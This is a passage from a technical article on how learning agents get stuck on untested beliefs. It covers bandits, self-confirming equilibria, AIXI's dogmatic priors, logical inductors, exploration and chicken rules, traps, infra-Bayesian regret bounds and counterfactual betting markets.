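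Patience lowers the threshold, but for any *g* below 1, some positive values of *p* are still too low for the learner to try the risky arm. A learner that counts only the current round's reward needs *p* to be above 0.5, while one with *g* = 0.99 needs it to be above only 1/101. The learner with *p* = 0.05 would try the risky arm if *g* were above about 0.947.

This learner's belief need not be a mistake. If 5 in every 100 such arms are good, then 100 learners with *p* = 0.05 are right on average. They expect 500 in total if they all keep to the safe arm and 477.5 if they all try the risky one. But if they all keep to the safe arm, about five of them never find out that their risky arm would have yielded twice as much.

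When payments vary from round to round, bad luck can also make a learner give up. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, simulated a learner with a familiar arm worth 0 and a new arm that pays +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The new arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so it is the better one. The learner starts out mildly pessimistic, as if it had already seen two successes and three failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, its best policy is to drop the new arm once failures, including the imaginary ones, outnumber successes by two. A failure on the first try, which has a 40 per cent chance, is enough. Under this rule, the chance that the learner ever drops the better arm for good is 0.4/0.6, or two in three.

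Fudenberg and Levine measured the share of time that such a learner spends on the better arm, with later rounds discounted. The share was 0.506 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0 at 0.5, where the learner never tried the new arm. They also tested the opposite case, in which the new arm succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and the learner starts out mildly optimistic. This learner always discovers its error, just as traders always correct a high forecast for an option that the agent takes. But it can lose more than the first learner before then. At a discount factor of 0.9, its share of time on the better arm was only 0.392.

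Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, studied independent arms that each follow one of a finite number of payment patterns. They proved that the arm the best strategy selects at any time has a positive probability of remaining the best selection forever.

### Data that cannot settle the question

A learner can get stuck even while it keeps collecting relevant data. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand models is true. At price *x*, the probability that a customer buys is 1.4 − 0.9*x* under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3*x* under the second. At a price of 1, both models give a probability of 0.5.

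Suppose the seller gives the first model a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3. The average chance of a sale is then 1 − 0.5*x*, and the expected revenue, *x* − 0.5*x*², is highest at a price of 1. A seller who maximises the revenue from the next customer therefore charges 1. Half the customers buy, as both models predict, so the probabilities stay at 1/3 and 2/3 after any number of sales. The seller earns 0.5 per customer, but could earn 0.544 by charging about 0.78 if the first model is true, or 0.533 by charging about 1.33 if the second is true.

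Harrison and colleagues call this an indeterminate equilibrium and show that short-sighted sellers often end up in one. They also credit Andrew McLennan with showing, in 1984, that a seller who plans ahead but discounts the future can end up in the same position. Sellers can prevent this by avoiding the uninformative price. If the two models' predictions differ by at least some fixed amount at every price the seller charges, the seller's beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast.

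### Dogmatic priors

The bandit learner considers only a few possible worlds, but a learner that considers many more can get stuck too. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, gives some prior probability to every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that AIXI can get stuck on almost any behaviour.

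Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior for AIXI and take any policy that a program can compute, where a policy is a rule that picks an action after each possible history. They then add an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. The new prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, weights the added environment and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.

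As long as the agent follows the policy, the added environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at 1 to ε.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and AIXI values a policy by a discounted average of its rewards. If the agent deviates from the policy, the added environment gives no reward. The ordinary prior has weight ε/(1 + ε) and predicts a value of at most 1, so the expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). If the agent follows the policy, its expected value is the same as under the ordinary prior. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as that value, given the history so far, is above ε. With ε = 0.01, the added environment has 100/101 of the weight and deviating has an expected value of at most 1/101, so AIXI can abandon the policy only if the policy's expected value falls to 0.01 or below.

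In an example from Leike and Hutter, AIXI predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only one guess in three right, although random guessing would get half right. In a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm that gives more than a trivial reward.

The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, including the true one. It also differs less from an ordinary prior than one might expect. AIXI's prior usually depends on a programming language and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. Leike and Hutter calculate that a program for the original language needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits in the language behind the dogmatic prior, or about 7 bits when ε = 0.01.

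For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little, because changing it adds only a limited number of errors. The next digit of a sequence does not depend on what the predictor expected. AIXI's expectations, however, affect what it does and therefore what it sees. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee exists for its rewards. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it does not in general learn to predict the results of actions it does not take.

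Their proof relies on an added environment that imitates the whole ordinary prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to sets of environments that lack such an environment. It pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell if it deviates, and the prior gives the copy far more weight than the original.

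The result has limits. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, threats about later rewards have no effect, and it does succeed at predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter also point to a class of environments where a Bayesian agent's performance approaches the best possible, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. In these environments, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. Choosing between the 5 and the 10 every day is a very simple example. A Bayesian agent that considered only such environments, and looked further and further ahead, would learn to take the 10.

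### Self-confirming equilibrium

In games, untested beliefs often concern what other people would do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. One can read it as requiring each player to choose the best response to correct beliefs about the others, including how they would act in situations that never arise. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine weakened this requirement in 1993 with the self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is still a best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only about situations that occur when everyone plays their strategies.

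A small game shows the difference. Two partners, Ann and Bob, own a firm that pays each of them 1. If either dissolves it, an arbitrator awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other, without knowing who dissolved the firm. The arbitrator gains nothing whichever partner wins.

Ann believes the arbitrator would favour Bob, so she expects 0 from dissolving the firm and chooses not to dissolve it. Bob believes the arbitrator would favour Ann, so he makes the same choice. The arbitrator never has to decide, so neither partner sees anything that contradicts their belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, although at least one of them must be wrong.

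The outcome in which Ann and Bob both keep the firm cannot be a Nash equilibrium. Let *a* be the probability that the arbitrator would favour Ann. Ann keeps the firm only if 3*a* is at most 1, so *a* must be at most 1/3. Bob keeps it only if 3(1 − *a*) is at most 1, so *a* must be at least 2/3. No value of *a* satisfies both. The game has the same feature as an example by Fudenberg and David Kreps, in which two players hold different beliefs about a third player who never gets to move.

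The difference can disappear in a game with only two players. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, a government chooses high or low inflation, and consumers' behaviour then produces high or low unemployment. The government gains 2 from low unemployment and 1 from low inflation. It would get 3 by choosing low inflation, because unemployment would be low either way. But the government believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2.

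The same visible outcome also occurs in a Nash equilibrium where consumers would respond to low inflation with high unemployment, so the government's belief is correct. Fudenberg and Levine object that consumers would have no reason to do this. The self-confirming equilibrium explains the outcome by an ordinary false belief that nobody has tested.

The 1993 paper included a theorem that, under a consistency requirement and some other conditions on beliefs, every self-confirming equilibrium has the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010) disproved this theorem with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

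Game theorists often treat chance as an extra player called Nature. In the bandit example, the learner is the only other player, and Nature's strategy is to make the risky arm pay 1. Pulling the safe arm forever is a self-confirming equilibrium, because the learner is wrong only about a move that Nature never makes. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the learner would do better by switching to the risky arm. The agent that always takes the 5 is in the same position.

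Evidence can even strengthen a false belief of this kind. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that both grant monopolies to foreign investors on the advice of an international agency. Occasionally one government refuses. Investors put all their money into the other country, so the agency concludes that refusing brings no investment. Its data include many refusals, but never one by both countries at once. If both refused together, investors would still invest, and total welfare per country would rise from 3 to 4.

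Laboratory games also provide evidence. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish losses that players accept knowingly from losses that they could discover only by trying something else. Responders lose money knowingly when they refuse a low offer. Proposers lose it unknowingly when they offer more than they need to. The unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the knowing ones. Subjects usually play only about ten rounds, so these experiments show that untested beliefs lose players money in the short run, but not that the beliefs last forever.

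More patient players experiment more, and with enough patience they learn how others respond to their own deviations. But some situations arise only after two or more deviations in a row. Fudenberg and Levine found that false beliefs about these situations can persist no matter how patient the players are, because the situations are so rare that learning about them is worth little.

### Agents that predict their own actions

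AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world it is learning about. The agent that consults a logical inductor does not, because the market also prices sentences about what the agent will do. Two works study Bayesian agents that likewise predict their own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines "joint AIXI", which uses one universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of its actions and observations. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of such agents interacting with one another. Their agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each including the agent itself, and follow evidential decision theory, as Garrabrant's agent does.

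If the agent's prior gives the true universe probability *w*, then the agent's total expected prediction error over all time is at most −log *w*. For *w* = 1/8, the limit is 3 bits. This limit covers only predictions about what happens, because the error in predicting observations is averaged over the actions the agent takes in the true universe. An action it takes with probability 0 adds nothing to the total, so the limit holds however wrong the agent is about that action.

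The same gap appears in the results on long-run behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's prior includes the true universe, the agents' behaviour approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. They need further conditions to prove that the behaviour is also close to the best given how the agents are actually related.

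Their main example, the twin prisoner's dilemma, shows that a subjective equilibrium can permit mutual defection. Two copies of one agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each copy believes that the other will defect whatever it does itself. Each then expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both defect, and each sees the other defect, as it predicted. Because they are copies, both would have cooperated if either had, and each would have got 2, but they never observe this because they never cooperate.

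Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior that favours simple universes makes such a belief less likely. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent with this prior starts out expecting others to resemble it. This is a reason to expect better behaviour from some priors, but it does not provide evidence about an action that neither agent takes.

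### Prior beliefs and initial wealth

The rich trader in Garrabrant's market plays the same role as the added environment in a dogmatic prior. The trader, with 98 per cent of the money, can hold the forecast for the 10 at 0.02, and the added environment, with 100/101 of the weight, can hold the expected value of a deviation at or below 1/101. Bayes' theorem moves weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted what the agent saw, and a market moves money towards the traders who won their bets. If the agent never takes an action, neither process gets any results from it, so the initial weights or fortunes never change.

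A Bayesian's stuck belief comes from its prior, while the market's comes from the initial distribution of wealth. The prior is part of the description of a Bayesian agent, and a critic can object to it directly. The logical induction criterion does not mention initial wealth, so a market meets it with or without the rich trader. Similarly, a dogmatic prior meets the requirement that AIXI's prior give every computable environment some weight.

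The trader criterion improves on Bayesian theory, but not for beliefs about untaken actions. The Bayesian guarantees above assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that the agent can do all the necessary calculations. A logical inductor needs neither assumption. A trader can profit from a single pattern without a complete theory of the world.

The two kinds of agent also choose differently. The Bayesian learner counts the value of information, while Garrabrant's simple rule compares only the forecasts for the current day. In the bandit example, the forecast for the risky arm's next payment is *p*, so the simple rule picks that arm only if *p* is above 0.5:

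| Probability that the risky arm is good | Simple rule | Bayesian learner with *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never tries it | Never tries it |
| 0.3 | Never tries it | Tries it |
| 0.6 | Tries it | Tries it |

In the middle row, the learner expects to lose 0.2 in the first round by trying the arm. But over all the rounds, trying it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 6.15, compared with 5 for the safe arm. The simple rule doesn't count the gain from later rounds, so much milder pessimism can keep a learner who follows it from ever trying the arm.

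The trap could remain even if the agent compared forecasts of its total future utility, because the market would still have to supply those forecasts conditional on today's action. The rich trader could bet that taking the 10 today leads to almost nothing on every later day as well, and that bet is also void as long as the agent takes the 5. AIXI with a dogmatic prior holds the same kind of belief, and it keeps its policy even though it takes full account of what it might learn by deviating.

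## Forcing the agent to try every action

An agent can escape a self-confirming belief if it sometimes takes an action that its beliefs advise against. Garrabrant considers a rule that makes it do so. Whenever the market's probability that the agent will take a given action falls below a small threshold, the agent takes that action. Bets on every option then settle from time to time, so a false forecast for the 10 cannot last. But the agent must also try actions that may be ruinous, and it learns only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly.

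### The exploration rule

Call the threshold ε. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent goes through four instructions on day *n* and obeys the first that applies:

1. If P(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take the 5.
2. If P(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take the 10.
3. If E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), take the 5.
4. Otherwise, take the 10.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the forecasts favour the 5, so the agent takes the 10 only under instruction 2. The sentence "The agent takes the 10" is then true exactly when its price is below 0.01, like χ in the first section. If the price stayed below 0.01, the agent would take the 10 every day, and a trader could profit by buying shares for less than 0.01 that turn out to be worth 1. If the price stayed clearly above 0.01, the agent would take the 5 every day, and a trader could profit by selling worthless shares. So the price settles very close to 0.01, sometimes just above and sometimes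 just below, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict. The agent therefore takes the 10 on about one day in a hundred without randomising.

Forcing the agent to try every action ruins the rich trader. In the simplified calculation, this trader sold 100 contracts on the 10 at a forecast of 0.02. The first time the agent takes the 10, the trader loses 0.98 on each contract, which wipes out its whole fortune of 98. The corrector, which had gained nothing after a million days, would now gain 95 on each of about 10,000 of those days if the forecast stayed at 0.05. It would make about 950,000 in total while never risking more than 5 on any day, so a market that kept this forecast would not be a logical inductor.

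The argument from provability induction in the first section now works too, because the price of each action stays at about ε or higher. The forecast for the 10 therefore tends to 1 and the forecast for the 5 tends to 0.5. From then on the agent takes the 5 only to explore, and with ε = 0.01 it earns about 0.995 a day. Garrabrant's exact claim is that the lower density of days with a 5 is at most ε, meaning that the share of such days so far falls arbitrarily close to ε, or below it, infinitely often.

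William_S's proposal also kept each action's probability above a floor, but it changed only the market. Here the agent's behaviour makes the higher probabilities correct, so no trader can profit by betting against them. For a similar reason, decision markets with human traders also need full support, meaning that every action has a nonzero chance of being taken.

With a fixed threshold, the agent keeps losing a little utility forever. It could explore less often as time passes, but not too much less. If it explores with probability 1/*n* on day *n*, it explores about 14 times on average in the first million days, and the expected total grows without limit. With probability 1/*n*², the expected total is below two, and a pessimistic trader that still has money after the last exploration can keep it.

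Demski and Garrabrant point out that exploration also has to surprise the agent itself. Suppose the agent explores every hundredth day. Market prices come to reflect this schedule, and a rich trader can bet accurately on those days and pessimistically on other days, when contracts on the 10 still net to zero. The agent then learns what the 10 brings on exploration days but never uses that information on ordinary days. The threshold rule prevents this because the agent takes an unlikely action only when the market assigns that action too low a probability.

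### The chicken rule

Proof-based agents have a similar safeguard in the chicken rule. Vladimir Nesov worked it out in 2011, and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, built it into an agent that can find out which statements a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, proves. The agent described by Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, follows three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
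2. For each action, find a utility that provably follows from taking it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

In the five-and-ten problem, the system can prove from the rules that taking the 10 brings 1. Suppose it also proved the spurious statement that taking the 10 brings 0. It could then prove from the two statements that the agent does not take the 10. By step 1, the agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove the spurious statement, and the agent takes the 10.

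Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem. One box holds 1,000. A second box holds 1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone or both. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs the agent's program, so the system can prove that taking only the second box brings 1,000,000 and taking both brings 1,000. The chicken rule excludes proofs of any other amounts, and the agent takes only the second box.

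If the formal system is sound, the chicken rule is never triggered. The agent would take any action it proved it wouldn't take, so no such proof can exist, and the rule never forces the agent into a bad action. The exploration rule, in contrast, has to be triggered repeatedly, because market prices are adjusted using the results of actions the agent has taken.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) studies agents that have no explicit chicken rule and know the order in which they search for proofs. For each action, such an agent goes down a list of possible utilities and records the first one that provably follows. If it could prove that it would not take an action, every utility would provably follow from that action, and it would record whichever came first. If the highest possible utility came first on every list, the agent would then choose an action it had proved it would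 not take, which is impossible in a sound system. If a lower utility came first, the agent might record that utility for its best action and therefore not take it. The paper proves that putting the highest utility first, which has the same effect as the chicken rule, is the only order that guarantees that these agents make the best choice.

Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its program. Benson-Tilsen also doubted that the rule would carry over to probabilities. An agent that takes any action to which it assigns a probability of exactly 0 might raise that probability only to an infinitesimal. Garrabrant's threshold avoids this problem because it is a definite positive number, but the agent has to carry out the actions.

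### Traps

In the five-and-ten problem, exploring loses the agent at most 0.5, but in other problems it could kill the agent. If an agent makes 100 decisions, each with a different fatal option that it takes with probability 0.01, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. Over 1,000 such decisions, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a button that destroys the world. An agent forced to try every action would eventually press it. Demski therefore considers an agent with no chicken rule and no forced exploration. It always takes the action that looks best, including the value of what it may learn. Like the Bayesian learner with two arms, it tries an unpromising option only if the information seems worth the expected loss.

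Such an agent will not learn in every environment, so Demski looks for conditions under which it would. The simpler approach is to assume that the environment contains no traps and that the market gives this a probability near 1 from the start. A stronger result would show, without assuming anything about the market's initial beliefs, that a sufficiently patient agent explores enough unless it believes in traps. Either way, the agent also needs good feedback about its utility, and probably an environment without Newcomb-like problems. Demski has not proved either result and leaves both as questions for further work.

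Even the stronger result would not protect an agent from the rich trader. The trader could bet that taking the 10 once ruins everything afterwards, and an agent that explores only when it seems worthwhile would never test this. AIXI's dogmatic prior works the same way. Forced exploration would expose the false belief, but it would also trigger any real trap.

No policy can avoid both dangers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two possible environments. In the first, a certain opening move leads to Heaven, where the agent suffers the smallest possible loss forever, and any other opening move leads to Hell, where it suffers the largest possible loss forever. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. If the agent makes that move with probability *q*, it goes to Hell with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the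 second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, and the agent cannot leave Hell whatever it learns afterwards.

Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Demski's essay, argued that the absence of traps is clearly sufficient for learning. If time is divided into separate episodes, with nothing carried over between them, and the agent has finitely many hypotheses, it can treat each hypothesis as an arm of a slot machine. Pulling an arm means following that hypothesis's advice for an episode. Standard algorithms learn to do about as well as the best arm, even if an opponent chooses the rewards.

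### Learning when mistakes do not last

Kosoy and Alexander Appel have since proved much more precise results of this kind in infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world in full. A hypothesis may give a set of probability distributions for the result of an action, and the agent values the action by the worst distribution in the set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) measure an agent by its regret, which is the gap between the reward it gets and the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known a true hypothesis from the start.

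The agent forms its beliefs with a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor that kept making reliable profits would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The odds therefore cannot stay far from what a true hypothesis allows, at least for the actions the agent takes. An additional pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market predicts more reward than the agent receives.

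Garrabrant's agent takes the action with the best forecast, but this one also considers hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out. Suppose the market forecasts 0 for the 10, but one such hypothesis predicts 1. If the agent only takes the 5, it will never see evidence that favors either prediction. The decision rule therefore counts in full the 0.5 a round that the agent would lose if the hypothesis were true. To reduce this figure, the agent takes the 10 with enough probability for the results to distinguish the two predictions. So it explores when an untested hypothesis predicts a higher payoff, and stops once the results refute that prediction.

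For episodes with fixed numbers of steps, states and actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows roughly as √*T*, where *T* is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as *T* to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, regret per episode falls from 0.01 after 10,000 episodes to 0.001 after a million, while the agent with a fixed threshold of 0.01 keeps losing 0.005 a day in the five-and-ten problem. Appel and Kosoy also improve a bound from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for slot machines whose arms each have a set of possible payment distributions. The new bound on regret is proportional to the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, rather than to its square.

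They also give a test for when learning is possible. It measures how much the agent could lose, given the best possible mix of actions, if a hypothesis close to the market's predictions were true. A hypothesis counts as close if its predictions for the actions the agent is likely to choose are within a distance *d* of the market's. If this loss shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of *d*, and the market's total errors grow more slowly than *T*, then average regret tends to 0. If the loss shrinks more slowly than every positive power of *d*, no algorithm can keep total regret below a fixed power of *T* with an exponent less than 1.

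The algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient. More importantly for traps, each episode starts afresh, so an agent that ruins one can still do well in the next. The bound doesn't apply to a button that ends all later episodes.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested how a cautious agent behaves when one option may be dangerous. One arm of a slot machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In safe worlds, nothing else could happen. In risky worlds, the arm that paid more often also cost the agent 1,000 from time to time. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table maximised expected reward under different priors:

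| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the infra-Bayesian agent where a Bayesian with a bad prior did very badly, but it led to high regret where there was little to fear. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls, and the Bayesian's 0.4 to one. Like the agent that always takes the 5, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided its best option almost throughout, but it did so by design. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

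### When an explored action differs from a chosen one

Garrabrant thinks exploration has a more serious problem than traps. The agent may take an action either because that action has the best forecast or because the exploration rule requires it. The results may differ in the two cases, for example if others can predict a habitual action but not an exploratory one.

To show this, Garrabrant changes the utility in the five-and-ten problem to:

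Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent still gets slightly more for taking the 10, but it gets far more if the market expects it to take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor is the same market that the agent consults, and so knows no more than the agent does. With a very small ε, the utilities are approximately:

| What the agent usually does | Price of "takes the 5" | Utility from the 5 | Utility from the 10 |
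|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | near 1 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Takes the 10 | near 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

An agent that steadily takes the 5 earns about 0.105. On the rare days when it explores the 10, traders still expect it to take the 5, so it earns 0.110. Traders learn this, the forecast for the 10 rises above the forecast for the 5, and the agent starts taking the 10 more often. Traders notice the new habit, and the price of "the agent takes the 5" falls. Both utilities fall with it, but on any day the 10 still brings 0.005 more than the 5. The agent ends up taking the 10 almost every day and earning about 0.010, less than a tenth of what it earned before.

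Once the agent is taking the 10, exploration gives it no reason to go back to the 5. When it explores by taking the 5, it gets only 0.005, because the market expected it to take the 10. The agent never learns from these isolated trials what it would get if it took the 5 steadily for long enough to change the market's expectations.

Every forecast here can be accurate. The agent explores both options, so bets on each settle from time to time, and no trader can profit by correcting a price. In the original five-and-ten problem, the agent failed because it believed something false about the 10. Here its beliefs about the result of a single unexpected action are true, but it needs to know what would happen if it took that action regularly.

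Garrabrant expects the same to happen in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. With the payoffs from the previous section, each player gets 2 while both cooperate. When the agent defects to explore, the opponent does not foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, so both get 1. If the agent then cooperates to explore, it gets 0, which seems to confirm that defecting is better.

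Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and will not hire anyone who would habitually steal. The interviewer might fail to predict a single exploratory theft, or might excuse it as an anomaly, so exploration would make stealing look profitable, even though an agent that stole as a policy would not get the job.

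Unusual circumstances can also make an action look worse than it is. In another example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would also make it insane and have many other bad consequences, so the agent expects the right path to turn out terribly. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, because the damage would cause the bad results and the right path might be good. An agent therefore cannot rely on random faults to do its exploring. Some environments also react to exploration itself. In one version of the Troll Bridge problem, a troll punishes an agent for crossing a bridge as an experiment.

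### Exploring early

If the problem is that predictors cannot foresee exploration, one possible fix is early exploration, in which the agent decides whether to explore based on an early stage of the market. On day 10,000, for example, it might look up the prices from day 100 and take any action to which they gave a probability below ε. The market could not predict this exploration on day 100, but it can by day 10,000, as can a predictor with enough computing power.

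Early exploration would solve the problem with the predicted 5. When the agent explores by taking the 5, the current market already prices "the agent takes the 5" near 1, so the agent gets about 0.105. When it explores by taking the 10, that price is near 0 and the agent gets about 0.010. Exploring an action now gives the same result as taking it habitually, and the results favour the 5.

But the current market also predicts when the agent will not explore. Stiennon (2018) observes in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* that this brings back the original problem. On an ordinary day, the later market accurately predicts which action the agent will take, so the price of every other action falls towards 0. Bets on those actions again net to zero, and the market's forecasts for them can be wrong. The agent has data from exploration days, but the later market can treat ordinary days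 as a separate case, as it could with a fixed timetable.

The agent could take its forecasts from the early market too, but that market has had less time to learn, so the agent would act less intelligently. *Predictable Exploration* recommends that the agent decide as early as it sensibly can, but does not define "sensibly". Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) requires the same choice between an early market whose prices are still chaotic and a later one whose prices reflect too much information.

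Stiennon designed a simplified environment to study this conflict without a logical inductor. The agent gives a forecast for each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest forecast, but in a small fraction of cases it carries out an exploratory action. Before making its forecasts, the agent receives two things:

- a prior, which correctly describes how the agent itself behaves and what results from each action;
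- an observation, which may contain useful facts about the world and also reveals whether exploration is about to occur.

The agent does well if it earns high utility and gives an accurate forecast for the action the environment carries out. Updating the prior on the observation represents the market's progress from an early stage to a late one.

Suppose there are two envelopes, one with 5 and one with 10, and the observation reveals which is which. An agent that ignores the observation can condition the prior on each action, because exploration gives both actions positive probability. It correctly forecasts 7.5 for each envelope and earns 7.5 on average. An agent that updates on the observation learns where the 10 is, but it also learns that it will not explore this time. If it usually takes the envelope with the 5, taking the other one now has probability 0, and the ratio formula again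 gives 0/0.

A good agent would use the information about the envelopes without letting the information about exploration spoil its forecasts. In a later version, Stiennon made this harder by not telling the agent how the observation encodes the two kinds of information, and defined an optimal agent for the revised problems. Stiennon hoped to eventually apply a general solution to logical inductors.

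### Whether exploration is a hack

Commenters on Stiennon's essay disagreed about whether a theory of choice should rely on exploration at all. One called it a hack and argued that an agent that is still deliberating doesn't yet know what it will do, because it could find a good argument for any option. In this commenter's view, that natural uncertainty should be enough for good decisions, without a rule that forces the agent to explore.

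Another commenter asked why, in that case, almost all algorithms for slot machines with several arms explore options that look worse. The reply was that those problems have many rounds, so what the agent learns early helps it later. A one-time decision has no later rounds, so exploration serves only to give the untaken action a positive probability. A different commenter agreed that exploration was a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, because where an agent's uncertainty comes from seemed a separate question from how it should reason about untaken actions.

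The distinction between repeated and single decisions is sound, and it justifies exploration in the daily five-and-ten problem, where trying the 10 once can improve every later choice. But natural uncertainty is a weak substitute for exploration, because the rich trader's forecast for the 10 is badly wrong even while the agent's choice is still uncertain.

Optimism can make exploration unnecessary, because an agent that overestimates an option tries it and learns its actual value. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent that considers many models of how its choices lead to results and acts on the most favourable. It needs no exploration steps, and it handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. But suppose the agent has a button that always gives it an electric shock. In one model,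 the shocks stop after the first press and the button then brings 1 unit of utility forever. In others, this happens after the second press, the third, and so on. Each shock refutes one model, but the agent then acts on the next, so it keeps pressing.

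## Bets on what would have happened

Exploration settles bets on every option by making the agent take every option. Another repair changes the bets instead of the agent's behaviour. Traders buy and sell shares in a counterfactual statement, such as "if the agent took the 10, its utility would be 1", rather than contracts that net to zero when the agent does something else. The shares stay in force whichever option the agent takes, so a trader who sells them too cheaply can't count on a refund.

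The shares are hard to value. If the agent takes the 5, nobody observes what taking the 10 would have brought, and a holder can only sell a share to another trader.

### A conditional with one axiom

Demski sets out a market of this kind in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. It adds a new basic statement to the language, C(A|B), which means that A would be true if B were. The statement has only one firm rule:

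if C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true

A counterfactual therefore has to match reality when its condition holds. If the agent takes the 5 and gets 0.5, then "if the agent took the 5, it would get 1" is false and shares in that statement become worthless. But when the agent takes the 5, the rule doesn't restrict statements about taking the 10.

Demski compares this with probability theory, whose axioms rule out incoherent probabilities but don't determine how likely rain is. On this view, which Eisenstat favoured for some time, a theory of choice should place a few constraints on beliefs about untaken actions and otherwise allow almost any belief. An agent with such beliefs follows a form of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what would happen if the agent performed them. Like Demski's agent in the previous section, this agent explores only when exploring seems worthwhile.

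One clear advantage of the new shares is that they give the agent a forecast for every option, even when it is certain what it will do. The ratio formula gives 0/0 for an action with probability 0, but C(A|B) has its own price.

These bets also tie up the rich trader's money. Suppose this trader sells 100 shares on the 10 at 0.02 each, and the agent takes the 5. Unless something establishes what the 10 would have brought, the trader might still owe 98. The budget rule then stops it from placing the same bet the next day, unless it first buys back the old shares at the going price. But the traders who bought those shares have also spent their 2, and they are never paid because no result ever arrives. The price of new shares on the 10 depends on whoever still has money, and may have little to do with what the 10 is worth.

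### A repeated Newcomb problem

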